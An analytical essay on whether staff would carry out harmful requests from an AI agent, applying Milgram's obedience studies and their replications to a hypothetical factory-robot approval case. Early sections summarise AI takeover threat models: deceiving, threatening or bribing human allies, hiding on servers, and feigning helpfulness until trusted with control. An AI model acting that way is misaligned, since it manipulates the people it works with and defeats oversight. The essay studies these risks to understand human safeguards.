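# Would Staff Carry Out Harm for an AI System? Obedience, Shared Responsibility, Self-Justification and the Conditions for Refusal

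## Why an AI system would need people, and what would count as a willing intermediary

An AI system that set out to do harm would often need people to act for it, because it cannot do physical tasks or prove an identity in person. The people nearest to it are its operators, meaning anyone who runs, supervises or works under the system as part of a job, such as an engineer who reviews its code or a clerk who works through a list of tasks it draws up each morning. Whether operators would knowingly do harm at its request is mainly a question about human behaviour. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people will harm others when someone else tells them to.

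Suppose a company's robots work beside people on a factory floor. An AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) writes the control software, and an engineer must approve each change before it reaches the robots. The agent asks for approval of a change that would keep the robots' arms moving when somebody steps within reach. The engineer reads the change, sees that people will get hurt, and must decide whether to reject it.

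Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used a fictional robotics firm much like this one to try out a method for judging safety decisions. They examined scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people who use it, and asked whether the firm understood enough to deploy the agent at all. The engineer's problem starts later, when the agent is already at work and the request is on the screen.

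### Why human hands still matter

Small businesses run by AI agents give a fair idea of where people are still needed. The San Francisco startup Andon Labs has put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in its home city. At the café, people brew and serve the coffee while the agent oversees almost everything else, according to AP's *The barista is human*. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs signed the shop's three-year lease before handing it to the agent. People may also be needed for their credentials. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how the café's agent applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit through an online service that did not require BankID, Sweden's personal electronic identity. Where a service does require it, someone who has a BankID must log in. People also carried out the dismissal that Perrigo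 (2026) reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, after reviewing the agent's recommendation, as Pandey (2026) noted in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

These errands are mundane, but a harmful plan would run into the same limits. Somebody would have to fit the part, sign for the delivery, log in or press "approve", and a person could decline at each step.

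Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in 2022 how AI systems might win such people over. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, supposes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinate against humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. They would have ample labour. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each.

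These systems would lack a safe place to run, because people could shut down their servers. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent servers and acquire property for them. On paper it would all be in people's names, so the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. His list of ways to recruit allies includes manipulation, deception and threats, but also sincere promises to treat helpers better once the AI systems are in charge, as they expect to be.

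How much such a plan depends on human help is debatable, and Karnofsky himself describes ways an AI system might do without it. It might conceal its activity on a company's own servers, or rent computing power by posing as a customer. A footnote to the Cold Takes essay adds that it could sign a contract digitally and pay from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. Karnofsky went further in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview he gave after joining the AI company Anthropic. He said that in many ways the best strategy for a hostile AI system would be to do nothing, be as helpful and honest as possible, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. A system that followed this strategy would not ask anyone to do anything wrong until it hardly needed human help.

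*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to the 2022 essay, tentatively argues that the picture of hundreds of millions of AI researchers turning on their employer leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of the world. Systems that do desk work would still depend on manufacturing, trials and other steps outside the computer.

Both points seem right, but for different periods. The need for people should be greatest while AI systems can plan well but do not yet control factories, accounts and weapons, and it should shrink as organisations give AI systems that control. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, warns that as AI replaces government officials, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or delay carrying them out. A person's refusal protects others only while the plan cannot succeed without that person's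 work.

### Four routes to cooperation

An AI system could get an operator's cooperation by command, payment, persuasion or deception.

Command is the route most specific to staff, who take instructions all day and seldom ask for reasons. The agent tells the engineer to approve the change, and the engineer treats this as part of the job. The agent's authority usually comes from the organization that employs the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers the shop's agent hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, so the agent's instructions to them carry the company's authority.

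With payment, the operator gets something in return, which may be money or a promise like the one Karnofsky describes. Threats belong in this category too because they also change the consequences of refusing, although most people would blame a blackmailed engineer less than a bribed one.

Persuasion changes what the operator thinks of the act. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that an AI system trying to take over could gain "legitimate human allies" by pointing to how badly people were treating it. He also worried that intense relationships between people and AI systems would leave humanity in a bad position. The interview nonetheless lists persuasion among the overrated risks from AI. That judgement does not rule out persuasion in the engineer's case, because a plan that needs one approval requires persuading only the person who can give it.

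Deception is different because it leaves staff with nothing to refuse. Suppose the agent describes a harmful change as a repair to a faulty sensor, and the engineer has every reason to believe it. The remedy is better testing and independent checks, since the engineer's courage or the company's protection for dissenters would make no difference. Deception therefore falls mostly outside the question of whether staff would knowingly comply. Karnofsky makes the same distinction when he writes of "unwitting, or allied" humans who might help to build robots with hidden back doors, as do Barrett and colleagues, who take British guidance on insider risk to imply that people may collaborate with an AI system wittingly or unwittingly.

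A willing intermediary is a person who carries out a harmful act for someone else while knowing enough to refuse. The person doesn't have to be eager. An engineer who approves a harmful change with shaking hands, after an hour of argument, is still a willing intermediary.

A person needs much less understanding to refuse a harmful request than to decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system. Barrett and colleagues argue that anyone making the deployment decision should be able to explain the case for safety, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. An engineer asked to make a change for an AI agent needs only to foresee that somebody will be hurt, and need not know why the agent requested the change or how most of the software works. A person can therefore be deceived about a great deal and still count as a willing intermediary. In the standard version of Stanley Milgram's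 experiments at Yale, 65% of volunteers went on to the highest shock level. The volunteers had a false idea of what the study was for, and the shocks were fake, but they knew enough to refuse because they believed they were hurting a man who had asked to be let out.

An approver who does not look is a harder case. Barrett and colleagues observe that pressure for speed reduces scrutiny, and that documents written by AI can appear coherent without anyone really understanding them. An engineer who approves forty changes in a morning without checking them has not been lied to, but does not know what the changes do. It seems fair to count such a person as a willing intermediary once there is reason for suspicion and they choose not to check. Before that point, the fault is carelessness or a workload that makes care impossible.

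### What three bodies of research would predict

Obedience means doing what an authority demands even though it conflicts with one's own values. A shop assistant is obeying if her manager tells her to put fresh date labels on old meat and she does it with a bad conscience. *Obedience to Authority*, Uzelac and Yang's teaching text on Milgram's work and its successors, defines the word more loosely, as following an authority's orders, often without questioning whether they are moral. By that definition, an assistant who saw nothing wrong with the labels would also be obeying, but her case would reveal little about whether people can resist.

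If operators act out of obedience, their compliance should depend mostly on the standing of whoever gives the instruction. Staff who regard the agent as a legitimate superior, or as speaking for the company, should often comply even while they object aloud. They should rarely follow the same instruction from a program with no place in the hierarchy. If operators complied equally with both, that would be evidence against the obedience account. Uzelac and Yang explain that researchers still disagree about the role authority plays. Milgram thought that his participants had handed over responsibility to the experimenter, while later critics think that they shared his scientific aims. If the critics are right, some of what looks like obedience is closer to persuasion, and an agent that staff thought was working for a good cause would be more dangerous than one that merely outranked them.

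Diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for an act they share with others or with a machine, does not require an authority. For example, four managers sign the same expense claim, and each assumes that one of the others has checked the receipts. If dividing up work affects staff in this way, an engineer who is one of six approvers, or who only confirms what an automated test has already passed, should let through more harmful changes than an engineer who decides alone, whatever either of them thinks of the agent. Engineers who share the decision should also tell an interviewer afterwards that it was not really theirs. If engineers who decide alone approve just as many harmful changes, dividing the work is not the cause.

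This overlaps somewhat with obedience. Uzelac and Yang report later work in which a sense of personal responsibility was crucial to people's decisions to resist an authority, whereas concern for the victim made people reluctant but did not necessarily make them stop.

The remaining body of research concerns self-justification, the habit of revising one's view of an act, or of the person it hurt, after taking part in it, so as to keep thinking well of oneself. For example, a driver who has parked in a disabled bay decides afterwards that hardly anyone uses it. Self-justification explains little about the first harmful request, when the operator has nothing yet to defend, but it should make later ones easier to accept. If this account is right, an engineer who approved a slightly unsafe change in March should have found reasons by May why it was acceptable, and should then approve a worse one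 more readily than a newcomer would. Psychologists call a related pattern the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. It would count against this account if operators grew more reluctant with each harmful act, or if those who had taken part were the first to report it.

All three accounts could be true at once, and in most offices it would be hard to tell which was at work. Unusual cases make them easier to distinguish. When a new engineer, deciding alone, approves a dangerous change because the agent is her supervisor, only obedience explains it. When the agent only makes suggestions and six people handle the change, obedience explains little. None of the three accounts explains much about people who act for payment. An engineer who takes a bribe needs little psychological explanation, and companies and the police have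 long experience with such people.

### What the classic studies leave open

The classic obedience experiments put a human authority in charge of strangers for a single session. Any attempt to apply them to AI and its operators has to account for the differences between the two settings, and it is not obvious whether any of these would make people more or less likely to obey.

The authority in Milgram's experiments was a man in a grey lab coat, backed by Yale University. Staff may find it easier to refuse a program, because it cannot look disappointed and they may have seen it make foolish mistakes. Or they may find it harder, if the program is usually right and they no longer trust their own judgement when they disagree with it.

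The participants were strangers to the experimenter and had no career at stake. An employee who refuses may lose a salary and, in some countries, a visa. But employees have colleagues to consult, perhaps a union or a professional code, and they know their workplace well enough to notice an odd request.

A laboratory session ends the same day, and the participant has to decide while the authority waits, whereas an engineer can go home, think about the request and turn it down the next morning. But by then the engineer may have approved several hundred of the agent's changes, nearly all of them harmless, and no single session can reproduce the effect of those approvals.

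## The Yale obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962

Between August 1961 and May 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested obedience on 780 people in 23 versions of one experiment. In most versions a volunteer was repeatedly told to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks, and had to decide when, if ever, to stop. The share who went to the end varied widely with details such as whether the experimenter stayed in the room. Those differences matter more for operators of AI systems than the famous first result, because an AI system giving orders would resemble Milgram's experimenter in some of these details and differ from him in others.

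### One session

Milgram advertised in a local newspaper for participants in a study of memory and learning. The advertisement offered $4 for an hour, plus 50 cents for the fare, and 296 people answered. He needed more, so he wrote to several thousand residents listed in the New Haven telephone directory. His first report, *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), covers 40 men aged 20 to 50, among them postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. The experimenter told them the money was theirs for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

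At the laboratory each participant met two men. One, a stern 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, played the experimenter. Milgram had trained the other, a likeable 47-year-old accountant, to pose as a fellow volunteer. The experimenter said he was studying the effect of punishment on learning, so one volunteer would be the teacher and the other the learner. The two drew slips of paper from a hat to decide. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always got that role, but he believed he had got it by chance.

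The participant then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said that they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

The shock generator in the main room had a row of 30 switches, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. Labels beside the switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were labeled only "XXX". Pressing a switch lit a red lamp, sounded a buzzer and moved the needle on a dial. The learner never received a shock, but the participant got a real one of 45 volts beforehand, which helped convince him that the machine worked.

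In the lesson, the participant read out pairs of words such as "blue box" and "nice day", then read "blue" with four possible partners, and the learner pressed a button to pick one. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one. For each wrong answer, the participant had to announce the voltage and give a shock one switch higher than the last.

Milgram added the learner's protests because almost everyone in pilot sessions with a silent learner went to the end of the panel, which left nothing to measure. In the first version after the pilots, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then stopped answering. Later versions used tape-recorded cries. The learner grunted at 75 volts, shouted at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful, and at 150 demanded to be let out. By 270 volts he was screaming. At 300 he refused to answer further questions,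 and after 330 the participant heard nothing. The experimenter told participants to count silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

A participant who balked heard up to four scripted prods, always in the same order. The experimenter first politely asked him to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on". If he still refused, the session ended. Otherwise it ended after three shocks at 450 volts. The pressure probably varied more than this script suggests. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) note in *Meta-Milgram* that the experimenter on the tapes often goes beyond the four prods.

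### What people predicted and what happened

Milgram described the procedure to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. On average they expected 1.2 of the 100 to reach 450 volts, and the most pessimistic student expected three. His 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, reports other groups' answers to similar questions. Psychiatrists thought about 4% would reach 300 volts and one person in a thousand would reach 450. In another survey, all 110 people expected that they themselves would stop at some point.

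In the first version, all 40 participants went to at least 300 volts, and 26 went to 450. Of the 14 who refused, five stopped straight after the 300-volt shock, when the learner first pounded on the wall. Four more stopped after 315 volts, and the rest between 330 and 375.

Many participants sweated, trembled or stuttered. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and Milgram had to halt one session because a participant's laughter had turned into a violent seizure. Many participants objected to what they were doing but continued, so this was obedience in the strict sense. Yet the experimenter could not punish anyone who walked out.

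Some participants may not have taken the learner's pounding on the wall as a sign of distress. In the second version, his complaints came clearly through the wall, and 25 of 40 participants still went to 450 volts. Milgram then moved to a plainer laboratory in the basement and had the learner mention a heart condition before the start and again in his protests. As in the first version, 26 of 40 went to 450 volts, and this version became the standard for later comparisons.

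### What the variations changed

The variations show what obedience depended on. The table lists the most informative ones, with counts that Haslam and colleagues checked against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

| Version | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: learner in the next room, with a heart complaint | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Learner in the same room | 40 | 16 (40%) |
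| Participant holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 40 | 15 (37.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 20 | 4 (20%); none in Milgram's own count |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 40 | 4 (10%) |
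| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 40 | 29 (72.5%) |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves a fellow volunteer in charge | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Fellow volunteer without authority proposes the shocks | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Office in Bridgeport with no visible link to Yale | 40 | 19 (47.5%) |

The version in which participants chose the voltage rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people enjoy hurting others once they have an excuse. The laboratory and generator were the same, and the learner still made mistakes, but the experimenter told participants they could use any switch they liked instead of instructing them to raise the voltage. Their average shock was below 60 volts, too weak to make the learner grunt, and 38 of the 40 never went past 150. One of the other two reached 375 volts and the other 450.

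Obedience fell as the learner came closer. In the version with the shock plate, the learner refused to put his hand on the plate from 150 volts onwards, and the experimenter ordered the participant to force it down. Twelve of the 40 participants did so and continued to the end. Milgram suggested that visible pain may arouse more sympathy, and that it may be harder to hurt somebody who can watch you do it. He also suggested that when the learner was behind a wall, the participant and the experimenter were in a sense a pair that excluded him. The experiments do not show how much each of these contributed.

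Obedience also fell when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Some participants pretended to obey, pressing the lowest switch repeatedly while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. Milgram thought that they found this easier than openly refusing. When the experimenter came back, he could often get people who had refused him by telephone to continue.

In the version with two experimenters, both wore the same grey coat and took turns explaining the task. At 150 volts, when the learner demanded his release, one told the participant to continue and the other told him to stop. Milgram's book reports that one of the 20 participants had already broken off, 18 stopped at that moment, and the last stopped one switch later. Some participants tried to work out which man was the boss. Haslam and colleagues instead counted the second part of the session, in which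 four of the 20 went to 450 volts, because the first part did not give every participant a chance to defy the experimenter. On either count, the experimenter who said stop largely undid the other's influence.

Milgram considered the refusal of peers the most effective of the ways he tried to undermine the experimenter. Two actors posing as fellow teachers sat beside the participant. The first refused to continue after 150 volts and the second after 210, and both stayed in the room. Of the 40 participants, 36 defied the experimenter at some point, compared with 14 in the standard version. A few told Milgram they had not thought of stopping until the others did, although most denied that the example had made the difference. Participants could also see from the actors that refusing had no bad consequences, which a lone participant could not have known.

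### Eight factors

Comparisons between two versions are limited because the groups were small and some versions differed from the standard one in several ways at once. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 of the 23 versions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants in the pooled versions, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts.

They described each version by 14 properties, such as whether the learner was a stranger, and used logistic regression to estimate how each property changed the odds of full obedience while the others stayed the same. Eight of the 14 had a reliable effect. The third column below converts their coefficients into multipliers of the odds. In the standard version, the odds of full obedience were 26 to 14, and a multiplier of 0.06 would reduce them to roughly 1 to 9.

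| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the odds of going to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Directiveness | The experimenter tells the participant to raise the voltage | × 0.06 without such an instruction |
| Peers who refuse | Fellow teachers defy the experimenter | × 0.08 |
| Closeness of the learner | From out of earshot to within touch | Lower the closer he is |
| Indirectness | Somebody else presses the switch | × 9 |
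| Distance of the experimenter | He is out of the room | × 0.3 |
| Intimacy | The learner is a friend or relative | × 0.13 |
| Legitimacy | A scientist, not another volunteer, is in charge | × 4 with a volunteer in charge |
| Consistency | The orders do not conflict | × 0.13 when they do |

The multipliers are rough. The estimates for intimacy and consistency each come from a single version of the experiment with 20 participants, and the whole model explained about 30% of the variation in who obeyed, on a common measure of fit. The direction of most effects is credible because it matches the raw counts.

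The exception is legitimacy, where the estimate implies that people obeyed a fellow volunteer more readily than a scientist. Most textbooks would suggest the opposite, and Haslam and colleagues warn that the estimate may be unreliable. They found no effect for the prestige of the setting. Obedience was not reliably lower in the sparsely furnished office Milgram rented in a run-down building in Bridgeport than it was at Yale. These results do not support Uzelac and Yang, who cite the same analysis as evidence that the perceived legitimacy of the science had the strongest effect.

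### The agentic state

Milgram's own explanation was that people who enter a hierarchy can pass into an agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes and so no longer feel responsible for what they do. In the opposite state, autonomy, people see their actions as their own.

In his 1974 book Milgram based this on an argument about how groups work. A creature that lives among its own kind needs an inner check, such as conscience, to stop it from attacking them. But a group that acts together under a leader needs members who will let the leader's directions override their own judgement. Such groups were more likely to survive, he argued, so humans evolved a capacity to switch between governing themselves and following a leader. Parents, schools and employers then train people to obey. A parent who tells a child not to hit smaller children is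 also teaching the child to obey.

The main trigger for the switch is the perception that somebody is legitimately in charge. Milgram thought that this depended on that person's position in the situation at hand. A theatre usher has no great prestige, but people go where the usher points. Once somebody is in the agentic state, small things can keep him there, such as politeness, an earlier promise to help and the awkwardness of walking out. He still has a conscience, but he now judges himself by how well he is doing the job.

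*The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram's 1973 magazine article, recounts sessions under changed names, and two of them show the role of responsibility. Fred Prozi, an unemployed man of about fifty, protested after 180 volts that the learner couldn't stand it and asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to the man. The experimenter said he would. Prozi kept objecting, and at one point wondered aloud whether the learner was dead, but he continued to 450 volts. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, stopped after 210 volts. She told the experimenter she did not want to be responsible if anything happened to the learner, and she held to her refusal when he prodded her to continue.

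Such cases fit the theory, but they don't establish that the loss of responsibility caused the obedience. A participant who says afterwards that he only did as he was told may be making an excuse, although Milgram believed that most such remarks were honest. The theory also does little to explain why the learner's closeness mattered so much. Haslam and colleagues found that factors relating to the learner predicted obedience almost as well as those relating to the experimenter, and concluded that any account limited to one or the other must be incomplete. That is one reason other psychologists have looked for rival explanations.

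### An AI system in the experimenter's place

Suppose an AI agent takes the experimenter's role, and the participant is the engineer who must approve its changes to the factory robots. None of Milgram's versions had a machine giving the orders, so the eight factors can only suggest whether each feature of this situation would make the engineer more or less likely to obey.

An agent that runs work through task lists is highly directive. It names a change and asks for approval, which leaves the engineer about as little to decide as participants had in the standard version. If the agent only set out options, the engineer would be closer to the participants who chose their own voltage, and harm would be much less likely. Being directive is not the same as being forceful, however. Of the four prods only the last was a plain order, and Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) point out in *Shock Treatment*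 that participants nearly always refused when they heard it, though by then they had already resisted three others. (The Haslam in this case is Alexander, a different psychologist from Nick Haslam of the 2014 synthesis.)

Consistency should also raise obedience. Software can repeat an instruction in the same words as often as necessary, and a single agent has no colleague of equal authority to contradict it. This effect would disappear if the engineer's manager or a second AI system of equal standing told her to stop, or if the agent reversed itself whenever she asked for a second opinion.

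An AI agent that gives instructions on a screen is more like the experimenter on the telephone than the one sitting a few feet away, so its distance should lower obedience. But the experimenter on the telephone also could not see what participants were doing, which let some of them get away with using the lowest switch. Milgram changed physical presence and surveillance together, so his results do not show which mattered more. An AI agent is never physically present, but it may be able to read every log. If participants obeyed mainly because somebody was watching, an agent with that access could have more influence over staff than the experimenter had by telephone.

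Four of the factors depend more on the job than on who gives the orders. The engineer may work in a different city from the people on the factory floor, or she may eat lunch with them every day. She may press the final button or only pass a file along. In the version of the experiment where participants only helped while somebody else gave the shocks, nearly all of them continued to the end. Whether she knows of colleagues who have refused depends on how the company organises its work, and staff who each deal with the agent alone might never find out.

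Legitimacy is the hardest to judge, and the synthesis's puzzling estimate, which depends on two versions with 20 people each, doesn't settle it. In one, the experimenter was called away and gave an actor posing as a fellow volunteer the authority to set the shocks, and 11 participants went to 450 volts. In the other, the actor had no such authority and presented the rising shocks as his own idea, and only four participants went to 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues attribute the low figure to the lack of a directive from the experimenter. However, Milgram's book describes the actor as insisting throughout that the shocks must go up, so his lack of authority seems at least as good an explanation. Some of the difference may also be chance, because the groups were so small.

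An AI agent whose company has put it in charge of a team resembles the volunteer with delegated authority. If the comparison holds, staff may obey it even if they have a low opinion of it, because the authority belongs to the company. The Bridgeport result also suggests this, since an unknown firm in a shabby building had enough standing to get full obedience from almost half its participants.

The agent's lack of a human face could even add to its authority. In the opening chapter of his book, Milgram used the term counteranthropomorphism for the tendency to treat human-made systems as if they were beyond human control. When the experimenter said that the experiment required them to continue, participants seldom asked whose experiment it was, and one kept repeating that the experiment had to go on. An engineer might respond the same way to a message that the release process requires her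 approval, or she might take the message for a software fault and call her manager.

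## Repeats and re-readings of the obedience experiments

Researchers have repeated versions of Milgram's experiment for sixty years, and most participants still obey, but there is far less agreement about why. A result can be reliable and still mean something different from what its discoverer thought. If Milgram's participants continued only because they had guessed that the shocks were fake, the same behaviour would recur in every competent repeat, but it would reveal little about how an engineer would act on seeing that a robot arm is going to hit somebody.

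### Do people still obey?

University ethics boards long discouraged American psychologists from repeating Milgram's experiment. Elms (2009) describes Jerry Burger's study as the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States in several decades. In 2006 Burger took 70 adults through Milgram's standard version, which he made acceptable by going no further than 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. Burger (2009) reports in *Replicating Milgram* that obedience was only slightly lower than Milgram had found.

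Burger chose 150 volts because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the end of the panel. He could therefore estimate how many people would have finished, without making anyone listen to the screams. In Milgram's standard version, 26 of 40 participants finished, so about 33 of the 40, or 82%, must have gone past 150 volts. Modern results at 150 volts should be compared with that 82%, because comparing them with the 65% who finished makes them look misleadingly high.

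Burger's estimate assumes that people today would drop out after 150 volts at the same rate as New Haven residents did in the early 1960s, and no shortened experiment can check this. It also depends on the learner demanding to be released at that point. In Milgram's first version, where the learner stayed silent until 300 volts, stopping at 150 volts would have counted everyone as obedient, including the 14 people who later refused.

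One of Burger's results differed from Milgram's. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that seeing an actor refuse to continue did not significantly reduce obedience in Burger's study, whereas seeing two actors refuse had been Milgram's most effective way of undermining the experimenter. The results are hard to compare because Burger's sessions ended at the voltage where Milgram's first actor dropped out. Still, one colleague's refusal may be a weaker safeguard than Milgram's figures suggest.

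Many of the recent repeats come from Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Wrocław, Poland, who use Burger's shortened procedure. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) reports obedience about as high as Milgram's. In 2024 Doliński and Grzyb compared four groups of 40 people and found, as Milgram had, that people obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. The experimenter's sex seems not to matter. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 80 people in which 88% fully obeyed a female professor and 90% a male one.

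The Polish group also tested whether obedience depends on the backing of a respected institution. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, recruited people online and replaced the bulky shock generator with a small device connected to a computer. They varied whether the sessions took place at a university and whether the experimenter presented the work as science or as marketing research. Neither made a significant difference, which fits Milgram's result in the shabby office in Bridgeport.

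Milgram called his participants teachers, but they only tested a man and punished his mistakes. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) gave 40 people this role, and the learner memorised eight pairs of syllables alone. Another 40 people first spent about eight minutes teaching him the pairs, until he answered quickly and without errors. The shocks then began in the same way for both groups.

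Of the 40 examiners, 36 (90%) pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of the 40 participants (77.5%) who had taught the learner. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and a Bayesian analysis of the same counts somewhat favoured no difference. However, the experimenter had to prompt the teachers more often, a difference that was statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski think that people who have taught someone feel partly responsible for his mistakes and so hesitate to punish them. That is plausible, but they did not ask participants how responsible they felt. The teachers had also spent longer with the learner, and Grzyb and Dolinski concede that only a further experiment could fully separate the two effects.

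The 90% also calls for caution because the experimenters, to reduce distress, had removed the learner's final cry, in which he demands to be released. That demand makes 150 volts a turning point in Milgram's standard version, so these sessions stopped just before the hardest moment, and Burger's 79% cannot simply be applied to them. However, the experimenters told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their money, and most still pressed every switch.

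Such high obedience also makes it hard to learn what influences obedience. When nine people in ten obey, a group of 40 contains only about four refusals, so all but strong effects are hard to detect. The Polish results therefore show that people will obey without a male experimenter or a university, but they do not rule out modest effects of sex or prestige.

In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, the psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris count 20 replications around the world, some close to Milgram's procedure and some looser. In one of the looser replications, participants followed instructions to make negative comments to job applicants until the applicants failed an exam and lost their chance of the job. This task is much closer to office work than giving electric shocks is.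 Another replication took the form of a game show with a studio audience.

In virtual-reality versions, the participant shocks a computer-generated figure. Participants know that nobody is being hurt, yet Grzyb and Dolinski, reviewing this work, describe considerable stress and emotional tension. These versions cannot establish that people would harm a real person on command, but the stress complicates one of the arguments about whether Milgram's participants were fooled.

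### Did the participants believe it?

A participant who was sure that nobody was being hurt was not acting against his own values, so he was not obeying in the strict sense. If most of the participants Milgram counted as obedient were sure of this, Milgram measured something much less alarming than he claimed.

In 1968, Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that participants would have known, at least vaguely, that Yale would never expose a volunteer to dangerous shocks. Milgram replied with a survey in which 80.1% of participants said they had believed the shocks were fully or probably real. Russell's *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (2024) traces how the objection persisted after that reply and later gained support from archival evidence.

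Some of that support comes from an analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata that Milgram never published. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not fully believe it. Gina Perry told PsyPost that obedience was less automatic than Milgram had claimed and depended on commonsense judgements by people who were convinced to varying degrees.

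More support comes from interviews that the experimenter secretly recorded straight after the sessions. The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, 46 with people who had gone to 450 volts and 45 with people who had refused. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) summarises the reasons the obedient participants gave. Of these participants, 72% said at some point that they had thought the learner was not really being harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, and about 10% mentioned a kind of contract, since they were being paid.

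Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, reject this explanation. Their reanalysis of Milgram's data, which they also describe in *Scientific American*, found that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief, whereas the obedient ones should have been more sceptical if disbelief caused obedience. They add that people who knew the shocks were fake would have had no reason to sweat and tremble. The virtual-reality studies weaken that argument, since people can become upset over a figure they know is not real.

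Some participants' later behaviour is more persuasive. Russell writes that about 600 of them left the laboratory without learning that the shocks had been fake. The staff told them only that the labels on the machine were meant for small animals, so the learner had been in less pain than it seemed. One man later checked the death notices in a newspaper to see whether he had helped to kill the learner, so he at least had believed the shocks were real.

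The two camps disagree partly about who counts as a believer. Murata compared people who fully believed the shocks were real with everyone else, while Milgram's 80.1% also includes those who thought the shocks were probably real. Someone who was fairly but not completely sure therefore counts as a believer only in Milgram's figure. Asking afterwards is also a problem, because someone who has just given 450 volts has good reason to remember having had doubts. The interviews are the earliest evidence, but the man who had given the orders asked the questions.

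The participants' words suggest that "disbelief" covers several things. One told the interviewer, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". He trusted the experimenter to step in before anything terrible happened, but did not claim to have seen through the deception. This may be the most common form of disbelief in a company. An engineer who gets a worrying change from an AI agent might assume that somebody has tested the agent properly, or that a later check will catch the problem.

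Russell, working with Robert Gregory, answers the whole objection by arguing that participants did not need to be certain the shocks were real. A wall hid the learner, so even a suspicious participant could not be sure the learner was unharmed, and anyone who continued was risking another man's safety. In the version with friends and relatives, one participant said he didn't believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter suggested that he might as well finish, then, the man replied that he couldn't take that chance.

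This is a good answer, but with it the 65% becomes the share of people who would risk seriously injuring somebody on an authority's word. The share who would obey if they were certain of the injury is probably smaller, and the interviews make it hard to guess how much smaller.

### What the experimenter said

The experimenter departed further from his four scripted prods as the research went on. According to Russell, the experimenter strictly ended the early sessions after the fourth prod. In the late version with women, he told one participant 26 times to continue. On another occasion he left the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to go on, and came back with reassurance. Women obeyed fully at the same rate as men, 65%, but the two groups had not faced the same pressure.

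The psychologist Stephen Gibson, who has studied the recordings, considers the criticism reasonable but thinks that no experiment can be perfectly standardised. Russell points to the many independent repeats with similar results. In the recent Polish study, sessions ended after the fourth refusal and obedience was still very high, so improvised pressure cannot be the main reason why people go as far as 150 volts. It may well have raised the number who reached 450 volts in some of Milgram's experiments.

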